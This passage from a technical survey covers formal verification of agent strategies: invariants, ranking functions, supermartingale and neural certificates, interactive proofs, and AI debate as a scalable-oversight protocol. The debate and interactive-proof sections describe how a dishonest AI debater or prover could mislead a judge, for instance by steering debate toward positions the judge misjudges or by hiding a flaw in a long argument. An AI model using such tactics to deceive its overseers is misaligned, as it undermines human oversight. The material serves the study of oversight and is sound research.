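All three approaches still rely on a model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their 769-node tree wins at the original Pong, because they had no model of the game. Their proof of never losing applies to a simplified game they wrote themselves. For the pole on a cart, they replaced the true physics with a linear approximation and covered only the first ten time steps.

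The models that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learn from logs combine the agent's choices with the environment's responses, so they describe the agent only in the environment that produced the logs. If a tool starts to return different errors, the probabilities may change even though the agent has not.

Hudák and colleagues reduce the dependence on a single model by checking a controller against a family of models. In one drone task, the family contained 3,200 models, and their controllers typically achieved a value of 0.59 in the worst of these, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method. When they trained on randomly selected models instead of the worst cases found so far, the network did well on those models, but the extracted controller did much worse on the hardest model in the family. The final check covers every model in the family, but the guarantee holds only if the real environment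 matches one of them.

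## Certificates and interactive proofs that a strategy wins

In most of the methods described so far, the checker does all the work. A developer can instead ask whoever supplies the strategy (an engineer, a solver or an AI system) for evidence that it wins. Finding the evidence may take a huge amount of computation, but checking it can be quick. If the check is sound, the developer doesn't have to trust the supplier.

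### Numbering the states

In the server game with at most one fault, the evidence can be a number for each state that the strategy can reach.

| State | Number | Numbers of the possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| start | 6 | 5 |
| backed up, fault unused | 5 | 4 |
| copying with backup, fault unused | 4 | 1 or 3 |
| backed up, fault used | 3 | 2 |
| copying with backup, fault used | 2 | 1 |
| copied | 1 | 0 |
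| done | 0 | none |

The checker confirms that every possible move leads to a smaller number and that only "done" has the number 0. A natural number starting at 6 can decrease at most six times, so every run reaches "done" within six moves. The checker looks at each move separately, without following a complete run. The numbers come from backward induction, but the proof doesn't depend on how they were found.

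A losing strategy can't have such a numbering. With unlimited faults, for example, the agent can go from "backed up" to "copying with backup" and back, so the number assigned to "backed up" would have to be smaller than itself.

A formula can replace the table. If k faults are still possible, "backed up" gets the number 2k + 3, "copying with backup" gets 2k + 2, and "start" gets 2k + 4. A fault during copying leads to "backed up" with k − 1 faults left, so the number drops from 2k + 2 to 2(k − 1) + 3 = 2k + 1. The other moves are just as easy to check. If the environment may cause up to a million faults, a search has to visit about four million states, but the same few inequalities prove that the agent wins.

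### Invariants, ranking functions and progress measures

For a safety objective, the usual certificate is an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that meets these conditions:

- It contains the starting state.
- It contains no forbidden state.
- No move that the strategy or the environment can make leads out of it.

A run that starts in the set can never leave it, so the forbidden event never happens. In the server game with unlimited faults, the set of "start", "backed up", "copying with backup", "copied" and "done" proves that an agent that backs up first never loses the data. The set of all states except "lost" does not prove this, even though the agent never leaves it, because it contains "copying without backup", and a fault leads from there to "lost". Finding an invariant often means strengthening a true statement in this way until checking individual steps is enough to prove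 it.

For ten servers, the condition "no server is lost or copying without a backup" holds in 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint states. If each move changes only one server, the checker only has to check the rules for one server. The rule that makes server 4 wait for server 3 can't break the invariant, since it only removes moves. For a game with a compact description, checking an invariant written as a formula is in coNP, because a single move from a state that satisfies the formula to one that doesn't is enough to refute it. Without an invariant, checking the strategy is PSPACE-complete.

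For a reachability objective, the certificate is a ranking function, which assigns each state a value that falls with every move until the goal is reached. The values must come from a well-founded order, such as the natural numbers, in which no sequence can fall forever. The integers are not well-founded, as Kura and Unno (2026) illustrate in *Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics* with a loop that subtracts 1 from x until x is 0. The value of x falls at every step, but if x starts at −1, the loop never stops. The proof therefore also needs the invariant x ≥ 0, and together with the ranking function this shows that the loop stops from every non-negative starting value.

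In some games, the natural numbers don't provide enough values for all the states. Suppose the environment begins by choosing any finite number of faults, k. The formula above works for every state after that choice, but the starting state needs a value larger than every natural number. Adding one such value keeps the order well-founded, because the first move from the starting state leads to a state whose value is a natural number.

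For a parity objective, the values may rise on some moves. A progress measure gives each state a list of counters, one for each odd priority, with the highest priority first. For a move from a state with priority p, the checker compares only the counters for priorities of at least p, in dictionary order. This part of the list must not increase, and it must decrease if p is odd. Suppose the agent could get into a loop whose largest priority was 5. The counters for priorities of at least 5 would never increase along the loop and would decrease at least once, so they couldn't return to their original values. The same argument applies to any odd priority, so every loop has an even largest priority and the agent wins.

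In the version of the server game where the agent wins if it finishes or if infinitely many faults occur, the only odd priority is 1, so one counter is enough:

| State | Priority | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 |
| backed up | 2 | 0 |
| copying with backup | 1 | 2 |
| copied | 1 | 1 |
| done | 2 | 0 |

The counter rises from 0 to 2 when the agent starts copying, which the rule allows because "backed up" has priority 2. Every move from a state with priority 1 lowers the counter.

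Kura and Unno extend this method to programs with infinitely many states. To prove a claim about a program, they search for an invariant and a relation that generalises ranking functions to parity objectives. A suitable pair exists exactly when the claim is true. Their solver looks for relations of a few fixed shapes and can fail on a true claim. Any such solver must fail on some true claims, because no algorithm can confirm all of them for arbitrary programs.

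### Values that fall on average

If the environment is random, the value only has to fall on average. Suppose each copy fails with probability 1/2, with no limit on the number of failures. We can assign 6 to "start", 5 to "backed up", 4 to "copying with backup", 1 to "copied" and 0 to "done". A failed copy raises the value from 4 to 5 and a successful copy lowers it to 1, so the average after copying is 3. The value falls by 1 on average at every step, which proves that the agent finishes with probability 1, in at most six moves on average.

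A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. It can also prove that an agent probably reaches its goal without passing through an unsafe state. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use a function V that is never negative and meets the following conditions for a required probability ρ:

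- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

For ρ = 0.95, the threshold is 20. A gambler who starts with one dollar, can't go into debt and never gets favourable odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. For the same reason, the system reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 5 percent. Since V can't fall forever without becoming negative, all other runs reach the goal, except for a set of probability zero.

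### Training a network to be the certificate

Such a function is hard to write by hand for a learned policy, so researchers train a second network to compute it. For a safety objective without randomness, this network can compute a barrier function, which is at most 0 at the start, positive in every forbidden state, and never goes from 0 or below to a positive value in one step. The states where it is at most 0 form an inductive invariant. For the speed controller that halves every deviation x, the function |x| − 1 works, and checking a single step is enough, however long the controller runs.

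Badings and colleagues alternate between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains the second network on sampled states. The verifier divides the state space into small cells and tests one point in each, with a safety margin that depends on how steeply the networks and the environment model can change. It returns the points that fail, and the learner trains on them. High probabilities make this difficult. For ρ = 0.999999, V has to rise from 1 to a million, so it must be steep somewhere. They therefore train the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14.

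*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification for systems that change continuously in time. The training loss is an upper bound on how badly the network violates the conditions anywhere in each cell, so a loss of zero proves that the network satisfies them. The paper also offers a method that needs less computation but tests the conditions only at random states.

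| Method | State variables | Proven probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | 2 | 0.999999 | 42 to 175 s |
| Badings and colleagues, planar robot | 3 | 0.9999 | 400 s |
| Badings and colleagues | 4 | 0.9999 | up to 90 min, in 5 of 10 attempts |
| Kong and colleagues, full proof | 3 | 0.95 | 640 s |
| Kong and colleagues, full proof | 4 | 0.95 | 4,241 s |
| Kong and colleagues, full proof | 5 | 0.95 | 114,282 s |
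| Kong and colleagues, random states | 10 | 0.999994, if the conditions hold everywhere | 94 s |

The full proofs by Kong and colleagues in this table are for a simple random process, which they chose because they could add variables without changing its structure. Going from three variables to five multiplied the time by about 180, to almost 32 hours. For ten variables, the sampling method shows with very high confidence that the conditions fail on at most 0.013 percent of the state space. This is much weaker than a proof, because every run can still pass through a small region where they fail.

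Kong and colleagues trained a controller and its certificate together for systems with at most three variables. One of the three-variable systems was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from hovering to forward flight. The method took almost 23 hours on this model with a required probability of 0.95. Badings and colleagues' learner also adjusts the policy during training. In both cases, the proof covers the final policy network and needs no finite encoding, but it doesn't show that the original policy was safe.

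Reinforcement learning may already produce much of the certificate. It often estimates a value function, which gives the expected total reward from each state under a policy, with later rewards counting for less. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with suitable rewards, a simple transformation turns this function into a certificate. Suppose the agent in the server game receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in "done", and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The largest possible total is 10. If no faults occur, subtracting each state's value from 10 gives a number that falls with every move, from about 3.44 at "start" to 2.71, 1.9, 1 and finally 0 at "done".

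Abate and colleagues prove this for all LTL objectives, if the policy meets the objective with probability 1 and a bound on certain expected waiting times holds. Their experiments used small grid worlds and computed the values exactly. A network trained by reinforcement learning would only approximate them, so a solver would still have to check the result.

All these systems have a few numerical state variables whose ranges a verifier can divide into cells. The text a language model reads has no comparable structure, so these methods don't transfer directly to language-model agents.

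### Certifying the value of a concurrent game

In a concurrent stochastic game, both players move at the same time, and chance may affect the next state. The value of the game is the highest average payoff that the agent can guarantee, or approach as closely as it likes. Good strategies may need tiny probabilities such as 2^(−2^30), which has more than 300 million zeros after the decimal point. In November 2026, *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* solved the long-standing problem of finding short certificates for the approximate value.

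The certificate contains a strategy for each player and, for every state, a lower and an upper bound on what those strategies guarantee. The checker substitutes the bounds once into the equations that relate each state's value to its neighbours' values. It accepts the bounds only if no lower bound falls and no upper bound rises.

Suppose an agent succeeds in each round with probability 0.2, fails with probability 0.3 and otherwise tries again. Its chance of eventual success satisfies

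v = 0.2 + 0.5v,

so v = 0.4. A checker can confirm the bounds 0.3 and 0.5 without solving the equation. Substituting them gives 0.35 and 0.45, so the interval has shrunk. Further substitutions would keep shrinking it towards the true value, so the original interval must contain that value. A false lower bound of 0.45 fails the test, because substitution gives 0.425.

If the game stays in a state forever without success, the equation for that state is just v = v, and every false bound would pass. The method therefore multiplies future payoffs by a factor slightly below 1, so that v = 0 is the only solution. This factor has to be extremely close to 1, but writing numbers as short sums of powers of two keeps it and the tiny probabilities compact, and the whole check takes polynomial time. Earlier methods needed a solver for NP problems to check the strategies.

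A suitable certificate always exists, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time. The method also works for parity objectives and for agents with limited memory that see only part of the state, provided the opponent sees both the state and the agent's memory. It doesn't settle the exact question of whether the value is at least 1/2, because values can be so close to 1/2 that distinguishing them from it takes exponentially many digits.

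### Games without short certificates

Unless NP equals PSPACE, every PSPACE-complete family of games includes some that the agent can win but that have no short certificate, meaning one of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. This holds even for certificates that avoid writing out the strategy. If every winnable game in such a family had a short certificate, deciding whether the agent has a winning strategy would be in NP. Every problem in PSPACE reduces to this one, so NP would equal PSPACE. The games that Żyndul studied, in which play stops at the first repeated state, form such a family.

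For LTL objectives, this holds without any unproved assumption, because the existence problem is 2EXPTIME-complete and 2EXPTIME is known to be larger than EXPTIME, and therefore larger than NP.

A similar argument applies to invariants. If every safe system with a compact description had an invariant formula of polynomial length, checking safety would mean asking whether some formula passes a quick test on every move. This would put all of PSPACE in Σ₂ᴾ, which few complexity theorists expect. An individual game may still have a very short certificate, as the server game does.

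### Asking random questions

An interactive proof replaces the written certificate with an exchange of messages between a powerful prover and a verifier limited to polynomial time. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Hammond and Adam-Day state its two requirements in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025). Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that any prover, even a deceptive one, has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

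Random questions help because a false claim forces the prover into further false claims. Suppose a prover claims that the formula x ∨ y has four satisfying assignments, when it has three. The polynomial f(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum of its four values is the number of satisfying assignments. We can also evaluate f at numbers other than 0 and 1. The verifier does this modulo 101, keeping only remainders after division by 101:

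1. The verifier asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a polynomial in x. The correct answer, x + 1, gives 1 + 2 = 3 for x = 0 and x = 1. To defend the claim of four, the prover has to lie, for example with 2x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random x between 0 and 100, such as 7. The prover's polynomial gives 15, while the correct one gives 8. The two agree only at x = 0, so the prover almost certainly has another false claim to defend.
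3. The verifier asks for f(7, y) as a polynomial in y. The correct answer is 7 − 6y. The prover's answer has to add up to 15 for y = 0 and y = 1, so it might be 7 + y.
4. The verifier picks a random y, such as 5. The prover's polynomial gives 12, but f(7, 5) = −23, which is 78 modulo 101. The verifier can calculate this without help, and rejects the claim.

The verifier misses the lie with probability at most 2/101, and a larger modulus makes it negligible. With 50 variables, the sum has 2^50 terms, about 10^15, but the protocol needs only 50 rounds.

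A game adds choices by two players. If the environment chooses between two moves, the agent has to win after both, so the verifier multiplies the two results. If the agent chooses, it only has to win after one of them, so the verifier combines the results a and b as a + b − ab, the arithmetic version of "or". Adi Shamir added steps that keep the polynomials small, and proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a theorem usually written IP = PSPACE.

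A prover can therefore convince a developer that an agent has a winning strategy in one of Żyndul's games, even if the strategy is too large to write down. Since checking a strategy given as a circuit is in PSPACE too, the same method could in principle prove that a particular trained network wins. However, the prover may need exponential time, and the game needs a precise mathematical description. Two provers who can't communicate with each other can prove more, because the verifier can cross-examine them. Such proofs exist for every problem in NEXP, including whether there is a winning strategy table of exponential length.

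### Debate as a game about a claim

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions that have no precise description. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the claim is that the agent in a deployment game can reach its goal within 60 moves. One debater chooses the agent's moves and the other chooses the environment's. The judge looks only at the resulting run, which is one of more than a billion possible histories if the environment makes 30 choices. If the claim is true, the first debater can win whatever the second does, and if it is false, the second can win.

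With a polynomial-time judge, debates of this kind can decide every problem in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. The forum post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* stresses that a judge may have to trust the outcome without being able to verify it. Without optimal play, the transcript would have to prove the claim by itself, which would make it a short certificate, so debate would reach only NP. A false claim can win a debate if the opposing debater misses the flaw or deliberately lets it pass, whereas the soundness of an interactive proof holds against every prover.

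A commenter on the post objects that physical machines can't solve problems outside P, so real debaters can't play optimally on the hardest questions, and a safety argument that assumes optimal play doesn't apply to them. Another replies that it is still useful to know how a method would perform at its optimum, and that complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, rather than what people can do. For example, a person can solve a small SAT problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Both points are sound, so the theoretical result is a reason to study debate but doesn't guarantee anything about a debate between two particular AI systems.

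The judge must also be right about the final step. If a judge errs on one position in a thousand, the dishonest debater will try to steer the debate to one of those positions, so the judge's error rate on typical positions does not bound how often false claims win.

### What honesty costs

Defending a true claim may require far more computation than the honest debater has. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem with doubly-efficient debate, in which the debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does much less computation. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Hammond and Adam-Day report that, under suitable assumptions, this approach can verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of questions to a human.

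This combines well with ranking functions. A debater could assign numbers to a million states, and the opponent would only have to name one move that fails to lower the number. The judge would then compare two numbers. But the method covers only claims that an honest debater can establish in polynomial time, so it leaves out much of PSPACE.

It also assumes that the opponent can locate the error. A dishonest debater might present an argument with 100 steps in which neither side can find the flawed one. In prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers proposed in 2025, the prover splits a claim into smaller claims and the estimator assigns each a probability. If all 100 steps must be correct and the estimator independently gives each a probability of 0.99, the whole argument has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The estimator can therefore express doubt without finding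 the flaw, and it needs about as much computing power as the prover. The protocol also assumes that true claims have arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such small changes in probability. A correct 100-step argument of this type would fail that condition, so an honest prover would have to find a more robust one.

### Experiments with neural provers and verifiers

Hammond and Adam-Day trained neural networks as both provers and verifiers. In the first experiment, a verifier too limited to solve the task alone had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points had the same structure. After training with a single prover over several rounds of questions, it was almost always right. Debate and two other protocols did not improve on this result, which the researchers attribute mainly to the task, since a simple question-and-answer method can solve it.

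The second experiment was closer to checking an agent's work. GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Training with one or two provers over several rounds improved accuracy by around 11 percent compared with a verifier trained alone, and the other protocols helped less. The researchers also ran each case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this number substantially, and the version with two provers reduced it most.

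Part of the advantage may come from the training method. The verifiers learned only from cases they had judged correctly, which made the verifier trained alone too reluctant to accept programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its judgements with the correct answers during training, its accuracy rose sharply. The same change had small and mixed effects on the protocols.

The experiments also lack the soundness that makes interactive proofs valuable. Shamir's verifier follows fixed rules, and a theorem limits how often any prover can deceive it. Here the verifier is a network trained on programs with known answers, and its error rate is known only from tests. A prover trained later, or on other tasks, might find errors that those tests missed. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their current method as a guarantee of safety.
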